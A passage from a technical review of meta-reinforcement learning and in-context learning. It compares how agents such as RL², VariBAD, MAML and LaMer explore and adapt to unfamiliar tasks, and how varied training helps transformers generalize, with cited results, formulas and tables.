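Four of five RL² agents learned to pull only the arm with a guaranteed payoff, earning a total of exactly 50. The five agents averaged 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. When Norman and Clune reduced the guaranteed payoff to 0, RL² did well. This change only lowered the available rewards, so RL²'s earlier failure must come from having to give up reward while exploring.

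The same pattern appeared in a grid world where the agent can't see its surroundings and the hidden objects are worth between −4 and 2 points. A first visit to an object loses 1 point on average. A third of the objects are worth more than 0, and these average 1 point, so the agent has to return to the good ones in more than three later episodes to make up for the average loss from exploring. RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still. In a more complex maze, where most reward locations were traps, both learned to spin on the spot.

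Norman and Clune's remedy, First-Explore, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. Training rewards the exploring policy for how well the exploiting policy does afterwards, so the exploring policy isn't penalized for its own losses. First-Explore scored 127.7 on the bandit. In the grid world, it scored 2.0, compared with 0.2 for RL².

They describe the failure as previously unrecognized, but others had reported something like it. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) reported that RL² agents found one goal square in a grid world and then stopped exploring. RL² did better after the researchers changed its training update to exclude rewards from exploratory episodes. The non-exploring networks that Lange and Sprekeler found on the learning side of their boundary may be another example.

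All of Norman and Clune's test environments came from the training distribution, so the results don't show whether First-Explore copes with unfamiliar tasks. It may struggle with some of them, because the exploring policy learns where to look from the training tasks, and the number of exploratory episodes is also chosen to suit those tasks. In the grid world, First-Explore stopped exploring after two episodes, which would be too soon if the rewards were harder to find. Norman and Clune also warn that an exploring policy with no incentive to avoid losses could be dangerous in a physical robot.

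Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about training on reward alone. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to estimate the value of each action, and had it always choose the action with the highest estimate. On three-armed bandits it scored 0.70, against 0.61 for Thompson sampling, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1. When training gave no weight to reward from later episodes, the model still explored on the bandits, but its score in a grid world fell from 0.67 to 0.41.

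The two results are compatible because Rentschler and Roberts trained their model on records of uniformly random actions. These records contain plenty of exploration, so the model could learn to exploit discoveries without first having to make them, whereas Norman and Clune's RL² agents had to learn from their own behaviour. Rentschler and Roberts also filled the model's context with random experience before each test, which may explain some of its early variety. In the grid world, the model sometimes found the goal by chance and then stopped exploring.

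### Failing to find and failing to use

A low score alone doesn't show that an agent explored badly. It may have found what it needed and then not used it. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the two by asking how much reward an ideal agent could have earned from the discoveries that the real agent made. If $R^*$ is the best possible return, $R$ the agent's actual return and $R_{\text{found}}$ the ideal agent's return from those discoveries, then

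$$R^*-R=\underbrace{(R^*-R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{exploration}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{found}}-R)}_{\text{exploitation}}$$

In Norman and Clune's hidden-object grid, HyperX explored slightly more than RL² and VariBAD but didn't use what it found. It ended with −0.2 points while the other two had 0.2, so judging by reward alone would make it look like the worst explorer of the three.

Rentschler and Roberts use total reward as their measure of exploration, which weakens some of their conclusions. When each bandit task lasted only one episode, their model's score fell to 0.04, and they infer that exploration needs recurring tasks. But Thompson sampling, which explores by design, also fell, to −0.07, on the same tasks, which offered no later episode to use a discovery in. Shortening the model's memory from 1,024 to 256 tokens lowered its grid-world score from 0.67 to 0.12. The model may have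 stopped exploring, or may have explored and lost the record of what it found.

### Language-model agents

Ordinary language models often settle too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents chose which of two other agents to give a job to in each of 50 rounds, and one of the two was better at the work. Across 30 runs, the agents tended to choose the better one either almost every time or almost never. Many settled on one within a few rounds, much like the Bayesian bandit agent that keeps choosing the worse arm. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple explore-then-exploit rules beat language models on every task and budget tested. When looking for the highest point of an unknown function, the models often found a minor peak early and used most of their remaining queries around it.

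Nobody had meta-trained these models to explore, so the results don't show what such training would teach. Poor exploitation may also have contributed to them. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. Every model they tried did worse than a simple linear regression at exploiting given data. The models were more useful for exploring when there were many possible actions with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good candidates.

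Stronger models showed both problems in later tests. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview on long interactive tasks. The model explored too little in 38 of them, and in 27 it gathered relevant information but failed to retrieve it or give it enough weight, so at least 18 runs had both faults. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore an environment before telling them their task. It counted how many important objects, places and states they found, then measured whether the exploration helped with the task. Coverage was poor, and agents that explored ineffectively could do worse than if they had started the task directly.

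Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily fix this. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent trained on simulated science tasks with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. The agent repeated failed behaviour instead of trying something else, and its score stopped improving.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, meta-trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to explore. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at each training task. After a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong, and it can read these notes and the record of earlier attempts when it tries again. Actions in one attempt earn credit for success in later ones, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt, so a failed first attempt can still be rewarded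 if it helps the second succeed.

LaMer beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site, when both used the same number of attempts per training update. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the agent has no hidden information to uncover, and the gain there probably comes from trying a different solution after a failure.

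Jiang and colleagues also tested the trained agents on harder versions of the tasks and on new tasks. They report that LaMer generalized better than ordinary reinforcement learning in both cases, which suggests that a learned habit of trying something else after a failure can carry over to new tasks. But an agent can beat that baseline and still do much worse than it did on its training tasks.

In LaMer's training, a trial ends as soon as one attempt succeeds, so the agent never practises looking for a better solution after finding an adequate one. On a new task with an easy small reward and a larger one further away, it might well settle for the small one, as the agents trained on short lifetimes did in Lange and Sprekeler's grid.

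## Does adaptation by gradient descent cope better than a fixed learned procedure?

A frozen learner's weights don't change on a new task, so it can only do what those weights already allow. A gradient-based learner such as MAML keeps updating its weights, so in principle it can unlearn behavior that no longer suits the task. In experiments, gradient descent often solves tasks on which frozen learners fail. But it may need thousands of episodes, and it can fail completely if the agent's existing behavior keeps it from reaching any reward.

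### What the theory promises

A recurrent network can in principle represent any procedure that turns data into predictions. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, proved that MAML is just as expressive if the network is deep enough, even though it only learns the initial weights and then adapts them by plain gradient descent. For any continuous function of the training examples and the test input, there are initial weights from which a single gradient step approximates that function.

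The proof builds such a network. With one training example, a gradient step can change a weight matrix only by the outer product of two vectors, which carries little information. Finn and Levine therefore chain $N$ matrices together so that their changes add up. For a training example $(x,y)$ and a test input $x^*$, the updated network computes

$$\hat f(x^*;\theta')=h\Big(-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,e(y)\,k_i(x,x^*)\Big)$$

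where $\alpha$ is the step size, $e(y)$ is an error signal that carries the label, the $A_i$ are matrices, and each $k_i$ depends on the two inputs. In the simplest version, each $k_i$ is a switch that turns on for one combination of $x$ and $x^*$. The sum then records the combination and the label, and the final layers $h$ return whatever answer the desired learning algorithm would give.

The result holds only if the label can be recovered from the gradient of the loss. Squared error and cross-entropy meet this condition, but absolute error doesn't, because its gradient is the same size for small and large errors. With several training examples, the result covers only procedures that ignore the order of the examples.

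This property, called universality, concerns what MAML can represent. It doesn't guarantee that meta-training will find good initial weights, or that the procedure they encode will suit an unfamiliar task. Some initial weights encode a procedure that ignores the data, because such a procedure is still a function of the data.

The theoretical case for gradient descent on unfamiliar tasks rests on consistency instead. A consistent learner $f$ finds the right output $y^*$ for every input $x^*$ as its data $\mathcal{D}$ grow without limit:

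$$\lim_{|\mathcal{D}|\to\infty}f(\mathcal{D},x^*)=y^*$$

Gradient descent can keep reducing the error on whatever task it is given, while a network with frozen weights has no guarantee of doing so. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accordingly says that MAML can learn any task, but only "under specific conditions".

Finn and Levine found this advantage in a simple supervised problem. They trained MAML and two black-box learners, SNAIL and MetaNet, to fit a sine wave from five points. The training waves had amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 and phases from 0 to $\pi$, and all three did about equally well on them. MAML did better than the other two on waves with amplitudes from 5 to 10 and phases from $\pi$ to $2\pi$, a phase shift that turns the trained waves upside down. MAML had trained with five gradient steps, but further steps improved its fit, especially outside the trained range.

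Those further steps reused the same five points, whereas in reinforcement learning MAML needs new episodes for each step. Infinite data is therefore a stronger assumption in reinforcement learning than in curve fitting.

A second assumption is that the learner can reach the best policy from any starting weights. Xiong and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement-learning algorithms typically don't guarantee this. Researchers still call MAML consistent by convention, because gradient descent works well in practice.

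The agent must also find rewards to learn from. In its simplest form, the policy gradient estimated from $n$ episodes is

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}G_j\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{j,t}\mid s_{j,t})$$

where $G_j$ is the total reward in episode $j$. An update in this direction makes the actions from well-rewarded episodes more likely. If every episode ends with zero reward, the estimate is exactly zero and the weights don't change, however many episodes the agent runs.

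### Adaptation over thousands of episodes

Xiong and colleagues tested how much of the theoretical advantage holds in practice. They compared MAML with RL² and VariBAD, a black-box learner in which a separate network infers the task and passes its belief to the policy. They tested RL² and VariBAD both with frozen weights and with gradient updates to the whole agent on the new task.

In the navigation task, the agent starts at the centre of a circle of radius 1. It trains on hidden goals along one quarter of the circle's edge and then faces goals along another quarter. The gradient learners had 2 million time steps (20,000 episodes) to adapt to each new goal. They had 5 million steps when the reward was sparse, and between 2 and 10 million in tests with the simulated cheetah and ant.

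The researchers measured the outcome with a consistency score:

$$c=\frac{R_{\text{adapted}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

$R_{\text{adapted}}$ is the meta-trained agent's return after adapting to the new task. $R_{\text{untrained}}$ is the return of the same kind of agent with random initial weights, and $R_{\text{scratch}}$ is that agent's return after training on the new task alone. A score of 1 means the meta-trained agent did as well as one trained from scratch. A score of 0 means it did no better than an untrained one, and a negative score means it did worse. The table gives averages over all pairs of different training and test conditions.

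| Method | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah, new speeds | Cheetah, speed to direction | Between cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², gradient updates | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, gradient updates | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

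The frozen learners did worse than untrained ones on ordinary navigation, probably because they walked to the wrong place. With dense rewards, an agent that stays at the centre loses 1 point per step, while an agent on the wrong side can lose 2. Assuming an untrained agent stays near the centre, and ignoring walking time, an agent that always goes to the middle of its trained quarter would score about −0.57. RL² scored close to this, at −0.49, so its memory seems to have done little to redirect it.

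Gradient updates raised the scores of both black-box learners in all five tests, and VariBAD then matched or beat MAML in four of them. So gradient descent can improve a learner that wasn't meta-trained for it.

However, a score near 1 doesn't show that meta-training helped, because an agent without it could have done as well with the same budget. Xiong and colleagues therefore also compared how quickly the agents reached their best performance. On most of the unfamiliar navigation tasks, RL² and VariBAD with gradient updates took longer than agents trained from scratch, because they first had to overcome the effects of their meta-training. MAML was faster than training from scratch on some of these tasks and slower on others.

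Meta-training was more useful when the new task was close to the old ones. If $a$ is the middle of the cheetah's training speeds and $b$ the middle of its test speeds, adaptation tended to be faster than training from scratch when $|b-a|<|b|$. Going from speeds of 1–2 to speeds of 2–3 meets this condition, but going from slow backward running to slow forward running doesn't. It was not always easy to judge how close two tasks were. Agents that had learned to run at a set speed in one direction adapted quite well to running as far as possible in the other, perhaps because they had already learned how to run.

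MAML failed completely on sparse-reward navigation. It searched only where goals had been during training and never received a reward. Its gradients therefore stayed at zero for all 5 million steps, so gradient descent could not correct its exploration.

RL² and VariBAD did somewhat better with gradient updates because their updates don't depend on reward alone. Both train a critic, which estimates future reward, and VariBAD also trains its task-inference network on the new environment. These updates change the policy's behaviour even when no reward arrives. After training on goals to the left, VariBAD followed one fixed path left while frozen, but with gradient updates it began to wander and sometimes ended up on the right. The wandering was largely random, so VariBAD wasn't guaranteed to find the goal.

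Xiong and colleagues also tried continuing meta-training on many tasks from the new range before testing on others from the same range. This worked better for the black-box learners than adapting to one task at a time. VariBAD scored 0.99 on navigation and 0.79 on sparse navigation, and RL² scored 0.84 and 0.71, though the comparison was now with agents meta-trained from scratch on the new range. MAML still scored about zero with sparse rewards. They suggest that more varied experience helps the black-box learners infer tasks instead of fitting a single one. The method is useful only if the designers can supply many of the new tasks in advance.

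Continually updating the weights sometimes caused a dip in VariBAD's performance on familiar tasks, so an agent would ideally detect when to start updating.

### Adaptation over a few episodes

When agents have only a few episodes to adapt, as a household robot would in a customer's kitchen, learners with frozen weights can do much better than MAML, even outside the training distribution. Such a robot couldn't practice for 20,000 episodes in each new kitchen.

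Melo (2022), in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, trained several learners to run a simulated cheetah at target speeds between 0 and 3, and tested them on 20 targets between 3 and 4. His own learner, TrMRL, a transformer with frozen weights, did best. Hoppmann and Scholz read from his graphs that RL² had a return of about −150 almost from the start, while MAML did no better than −400. They find RL²'s result surprisingly good but say its cause can't be determined from the published graphs.

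RL² could have done well by running near the top of its trained range, without adapting to the new speeds. In the usual version of this task, the agent loses points at each of 200 steps equal to the difference between its speed and the target, plus a small penalty for effort. The new targets average 3.5, so an agent that always ran at speed 3 would lose about 100 points per episode.

An agent that always ran at 1.5, the middle of the trained range, would lose about 400 points on the new targets and about 150 on the trained ones. MAML lost about as much in both cases, by Hoppmann and Scholz's reading, which suggests that it had barely begun to adapt, although the match could be a coincidence. MAML was also far behind the black-box learners on the trained speeds, where they lost only about 25 points, so unfamiliar tasks can't be the main reason for the gap.

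Melo's results probably conflict with Xiong and colleagues' mostly because the adaptation budgets differed. Xiong and colleagues gave MAML 10,000 episodes on each new cheetah speed, while Melo's agents had only a few. The size of the change matters too. Melo's new speeds began where the trained ones ended, whereas Xiong and colleagues also tested agents on running backwards after training them to run forwards. Neither paper reports results for MAML and a frozen RL² on the same tasks at both budgets, so this explanation is an inference.

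Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, show that very short adaptation can be unreliable. They trained MAML on a navigation task with dense rewards and tested it after one gradient step. When the training goals had coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5, as in the original MAML experiments, the agent generalized reasonably well to goals further out. Changing this range even slightly ruined its generalization, and training on the entire test range didn't help.

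Part of the problem was unstable training in the outer loop. All five training runs converged with the original range of goals, but only three did when the limits were ±0.3, two at ±1 and one at ±2. Mehta and colleagues changed only the range of goals, so tuning the other settings might have made training more stable. Their results still show that a learner that uses gradient descent in its inner loop can be very sensitive to its training tasks.

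A gradient step can also make a policy worse, which Mehta and colleagues call negative adaptation. A learner allowed many steps may recover from this, but a learner allowed only one cannot.

### Does the starting point need meta-training?

If most of the improvement on an unfamiliar task comes from gradient descent, ordinary training might provide as good a starting point as meta-training. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*. They trained one policy on many tasks at once, with no inner loop, and then fine-tuned it on a new task with ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared this method with RL², PEARL and Reptile, a gradient-based meta-learner similar to MAML but simpler to implement.

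Like Meta-World, the study was designed to test more than variations of a single task. It used three benchmarks that differ in how much changes between training and testing.

In the video game Coinrun, the agents trained on up to 10,000 levels and then had 2 million steps on each of 20 new ones. The fine-tuned agents learned fastest and reached the highest scores. The Reptile agents improved less, and the RL² agents, whose weights were frozen, didn't improve at all. RL² therefore failed even on the mildest change in the study, new levels of the same game.

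In RLBench, a simulated robot arm performs household-like tasks with sparse rewards. The agents trained on ten tasks, with a few demonstrations of each, and were then tested on an eleventh without demonstrations. Fine-tuning did as well as Reptile, and both did much better than PEARL or training from scratch. PEARL initially performed similarly to fine-tuning and Reptile, but it didn't improve with experience.

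Mandi and colleagues suspect that PEARL had never needed to learn to infer a task. The training tasks looked so different that a single image was enough to tell them apart, so the network gained little from using its record of past experience. If so, PEARL's failure resembles that of Lange and Sprekeler's bandit agents, which also didn't learn to adapt when adapting brought no benefit in training.

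On Atari games, which share very little with one another, no method had a clear advantage. The agents trained on up to ten games, then had 100,000 steps on each of five others. Starting from Reptile's weights helped on one game and hurt on two others, and training from scratch was competitive throughout. Most of these agents could adapt by gradient descent, but what they had learned from other games helped little.

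In the experiments by Mandi and colleagues, fine-tuning matched or beat meta-learning, and it was simpler and needed less compute. But the evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because they tested RL² only on Coinrun, PEARL only on RLBench and Atari, and MAML on none of the three. The RLBench and Atari tests also used at most ten training tasks, which may be too few for meta-learning to show a benefit. However, the paper also cites a 2021 result in which fine-tuning beat both RL² and MAML on Meta-World.

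One reason may be that MAML learns something close to ordinary pretraining. Hoppmann and Scholz describe experiments in which the early layers of a MAML-trained network hardly changed during adaptation, which suggests that the network had mainly learned useful features. They also note that MAML assumes the best weights for different tasks are close enough together to reach from one starting point in a few steps. The best weights for a task outside the training distribution may be far from that starting point.

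### Learning the update rule itself

Some researchers keep the repeated updates of gradient descent but let meta-training design part of the procedure. A learned optimizer is a small network that takes another network's gradients as input and outputs changes to that network's weights. Other methods learn the loss function and use ordinary gradient descent for the updates. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, places such methods on a continuum between black-box learners, which have little built-in structure, and learners like MAML, which have a lot. Adding structure lets a method benefit from what people already know about learning but leaves less for meta-training to discover.

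A learned rule can keep changing the weights and still fail on an unfamiliar task. Suppose a rule subtracts $\alpha$ times the gradient, and meta-training chooses only $\alpha$. On the loss $\frac12cw^2$, each update multiplies the weight $w$ by $1-\alpha c$. If the curvature $c$ varies between 1 and 3 in training, the safest choice is $\alpha=0.5$, which at least halves the distance to the minimum at every step. On a task with $c=5$, the same rule multiplies $w$ by −1.5, so each update moves $w$ further from the minimum even though the gradient is correct.

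An engineer would notice this and reduce the step size, but a fixed learned rule may have no setting to adjust. Xiong and colleagues suggest that inconsistency could be harder to overcome in methods that learn a loss function or other parts of training than in black-box learners, which can switch to gradient descent.

The best-known attempt at a general learned optimizer is VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues at Google released in 2022. They trained it on a wide variety of machine-learning problems, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (TPUs are Google's AI chips), and it needs no manual tuning. They reported that, even after this broad meta-training, it did poorly on models with more than about 500 million parameters, on training runs longer than about 200,000 steps, and on reinforcement learning.

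Later work partly overcame that limit by changing how the trained networks are scaled. In *μLO* (2024), Benjamin Thérien and colleagues adjusted initial weights and updates to the width of a network, so that a learned optimizer receives similar quantities from narrow and wide networks. Their optimizers transferred better to networks wider than those in meta-training, and also to networks five times as deep and training runs 25 times as long. In this case, making new tasks more like the old ones partly substituted for more varied meta-training.

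In reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues showed in 2020 that an update rule discovered in simple grid worlds could train agents on Atari games. Mandi and colleagues note, however, that the rule fell short of the best hand-designed methods. Kirsch and his coauthors developed MetaGenRL, which learns a loss function for training agents. Kirsch reports that its learned rules performed well on diverse robotic control tasks.

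Oh and colleagues reported a much stronger result in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). Their meta-learned rule sets targets for an agent's policy and predictions, and ordinary gradient descent moves the agent towards them. One version of the rule, discovered using 57 Atari games, surpassed existing methods on those games. It also outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks that had played no part in its discovery, including the Procgen games. Another version used Procgen during discovery, so its Procgen scores are not evidence of the same kind of transfer.

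The held-out benchmarks test whether the rule can train a new agent in an unfamiliar environment over millions of steps, not whether a trained agent can adapt within a few episodes, as RL² is meant to do. They are also all simulated games, so success on them doesn't show how well the rule would work on a physical robot.

A frozen network could in principle combine both abilities. Kirsch's work on Variable Shared Meta-Learning found that a recurrent network with frozen weights can carry out backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent, in its activations. The network reuses a small set of weights in many places, which makes it harder to memorize the details of particular training tasks. A learner with frozen weights may therefore do more than recognize familiar tasks, if meta-training gives it a general way of learning.

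## Does more varied meta-training make learners general?

More varied meta-training can produce a learner that solves tasks it was not trained on, including some that the ideal Bayesian predictor for its training tasks would get wrong. How far the learner generalizes depends on what designers vary. They can add more tasks from the same region of the task space, widen the region, or add new kinds of task. In regression experiments, adding tasks and widening the region have each turned a specialized learner into a general one, often abruptly. The results for new kinds of task are more mixed.

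### More tasks from the same region

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on a fixed list of linear functions, each with eight random weights. Each training sequence contained 16 noisy examples of one function from the list, with new random inputs. They then tested the transformers on functions with new weights drawn from the same normal distribution as the listed ones. These new functions had zero probability under the training distribution.

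The ideal Bayesian predictor for the training tasks assumes that only the listed functions exist. It averages their weight vectors $w_i$ according to how well each one fits the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{list}}=\sum_i p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise. The ideal predictor for all the functions that could have been drawn is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimated weights towards zero:

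$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+s^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far and $y$ holds their outputs.

With up to about 64 functions on the list, the transformer matched the list predictor, so it did as well as possible on familiar functions and badly on new ones. With longer lists it behaved more like ridge regression, and with 32,768 functions it did about as well as ridge regression on new ones.

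Even a list that long covers the space of functions thinly. By a rough calculation, the listed function nearest to a typical new one is still about a quarter as far away as a randomly chosen one. Predicting with that nearest function would give a squared error of about 0.9, compared with about 0.3 for ridge regression after 15 examples. The transformer also beat a blurred version of the list predictor, which replaces each listed function with a cloud of similar ones, so it was doing more than remembering the list imprecisely.

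Training on more sequences moved the transformer away from ridge regression when the list had up to 16,384 functions, but closer to it when the list had 32,768 or more. The second result is surprising because the list predictor would have had a lower training loss. The transformer generalized because it did not reach this lower-loss solution.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether too little training could explain the result. In a smaller transformer, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, four times as much training did not move the threshold. They acknowledge that any such experiment is finite, so the result could still reverse with much longer training.

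The threshold number of training functions roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from about 16,000 for 8 weights to about 65,000 for 32. Covering the whole space of functions would take exponentially more. The larger transformer needed more training functions than the smaller one, so a bigger network trained on the same tasks can be less general. However, the new functions were all linear, and Wang and colleagues found that adding more linear functions did not help with other families of functions.

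### A wider region

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how much of the task space training covered. Each task was a linear function whose ten weights formed a vector of length 1, so every task was a point on a sphere. Training tasks came from a cap around one pole. A cap with a half-angle of 15° is a small patch, and one of 180° is the whole sphere. The researchers tested each transformer on tasks from narrow bands between the centre of the cap and the opposite pole.

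Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135°.

An ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap could not do this, because with enough data it converges to the nearest task in the cap. For a 120° cap, the task nearest to the opposite pole is 60° away from it, which gives a squared error of $2-2\cos 60^\circ=1$, the same as always predicting zero. Transformers trained on caps as small as 45° did better than the ideal predictor near the opposite pole but still made substantial errors there.

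These transformers learned the general solution without training on the whole task space, but only when little of it was missing. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, and a 135° cap contains more than 99%. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about the same angle for functions with three weights, where a 120° cap contains only 75% of the surface.

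The transition angle was also the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers, but it depended on the kind of function. It was about 135° for a classification task, and either 60° or 135° for small nonlinear networks, depending on how the researchers sampled the networks' weights.

The number of training tasks also mattered. In a further 480 training runs, Goddard and colleagues varied the size of the cap and the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, the transformer learned only those tasks. With more tasks from a small cap, it handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. It generalized to the whole sphere only when the cap was wide and there were many tasks. A few tasks spread over a wide cap gave poor results even inside the cap, probably because they were too far apart.

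Goddard and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on linear functions whose weight vectors were at right angles to all those used in training. Transformers probably succeeded at the opposite pole, although it is further away, because even a small cap contains some variation in all ten directions. If the training tasks leave out a direction completely, the network gains nothing from learning to estimate weights along it. The distance between a new task and the training tasks may therefore matter less than whether training required the skill the new task needs.

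### When more tasks make performance worse

Adding training tasks can also increase the error on a particular set of test tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, showed this for a simplified transformer that learns linear functions with $d$ weights. The matrices $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ describe how much the weights vary across tasks, and in which directions. For large $d$, the test error is approximately

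$$e_{\text{scalar}}+\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}K\big)$$

The first term depends on how much the test tasks vary in total but not on the directions. The second is the researchers' measure of misalignment. The matrix $K$ assigns a penalty to each direction, and the penalty is larger where the training tasks vary less. If training includes more than $d^2$ sequences,

$$K=q\,F_\kappa(\sigma)-\sigma^2F_\kappa'(\sigma)$$

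Here $\kappa$ is the number of distinct training tasks divided by $d$. $F_\kappa(\sigma)$ approximates $(R+\sigma I)^{-1}$, where $R$ is the covariance of the tasks used in training, and $F_\kappa'$ is its derivative with respect to $\sigma$. The number $q$ reflects the remaining training error. The effective noise $\sigma$ is larger when the outputs are noisier, the training weights vary more or the context is shorter.

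The formula is easier to interpret when training tasks and sequences are unlimited. The penalty for a direction in which the training weights have variance $v$ is then

$$\Big(\frac{\sigma}{v+\sigma}\Big)^2$$

In effect, the network makes a noisy estimate of the weights from its context, then multiplies the estimate along each direction by $v/(v+\sigma)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 2, it keeps 80% of the estimate, and this shrinkage causes a squared error of 4% of the squared weight. If $v$ is 0.02, it keeps only 4%, and the squared error rises to 92%. The network shrinks this direction so heavily because large estimates along it were usually noise in training.

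If the test tasks vary only along a direction in which the training tasks hardly vary, adding training tasks from the same distribution does little to improve the network's estimates along that direction. The network also learns to use other directions, where the test tasks have weights of zero, and so picks up noise from them. The error on these test tasks can then rise steadily as the number of training tasks grows. Letey and colleagues found this in simulations with 120 weights, whereas error fell when the training and test distributions matched.

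They also trained a more realistic two-layer transformer on functions with 20 weights. Their measure ranked the test distributions by difficulty almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99). A much simpler measure, $\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1})/d$, reached 0.96, so most of the original measure's predictive power came from comparing the directions in which tasks vary. Both results cover only linear functions.

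Training on the same distribution as the test tasks is not always best. With few training tasks, the simplified transformer sometimes did better when those tasks were concentrated in fewer directions than the test tasks. It then learned the most important directions well instead of learning many poorly. This advantage shrank as the number of training tasks grew.

### Attempts at very broad training

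Researchers have also tried to make the training distribution so broad that the learner acquires a general learning procedure. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) generated tasks from MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with a random matrix and reassigned the ten labels. The transformer had to learn from labelled examples in its context which label went with which kind of scrambled image.

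All the meta-learners trained on tasks made from MNIST. With few training tasks, the transformer memorized them and did not improve as it saw more examples. With more training tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also learned new tasks from their examples, including tasks made from other image collections. The table gives the transformer's accuracy after 99 examples. Random guessing would score 10%.

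| Method | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Japanese characters (KMNIST) | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
| Variable Shared Meta-Learning | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% |
| Gradient descent without meta-training | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |

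The frozen transformer learned unfamiliar image datasets faster than gradient descent did, which is strong evidence that a black-box learner can do more than memorize its training tasks. Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of a network's memory predicted success better than its number of parameters, which may explain the LSTM's low scores. The new tasks still had much in common with the training tasks, since each was a ten-way classification problem with labelled examples in the same format.

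Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used a much broader source of tasks. They generated random computer programs and trained networks to predict the programs' output. The idea comes from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible program. Its prior probability for a sequence that begins with $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

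where $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$ and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. This prior gives every computable sequence some probability. If the shortest program for a sequence is $N$ bits long, an ideal predictor with this prior makes fewer than $N$ errors before it predicts the rest perfectly.

A trained network can only approximate this. A particular 40-bit program has a prior probability of about one in a trillion, and the networks in these experiments trained on 64 million sequences. The researchers sampled from an adjusted distribution that produced interesting programs more often, but most long programs would still never have appeared in training. Each program also ran for at most 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols.

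Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In the detailed results, accuracy rose only slightly, and only for transformers, although the paper's introduction describes the transfer as successful for large transformers. The researchers note that random programs don't necessarily resemble the tasks people care about, whereas text written by people does. In separate experiments, transformers trained directly on the algorithmic tasks also failed to generalize from sequences of 256 symbols to sequences of 1,024.

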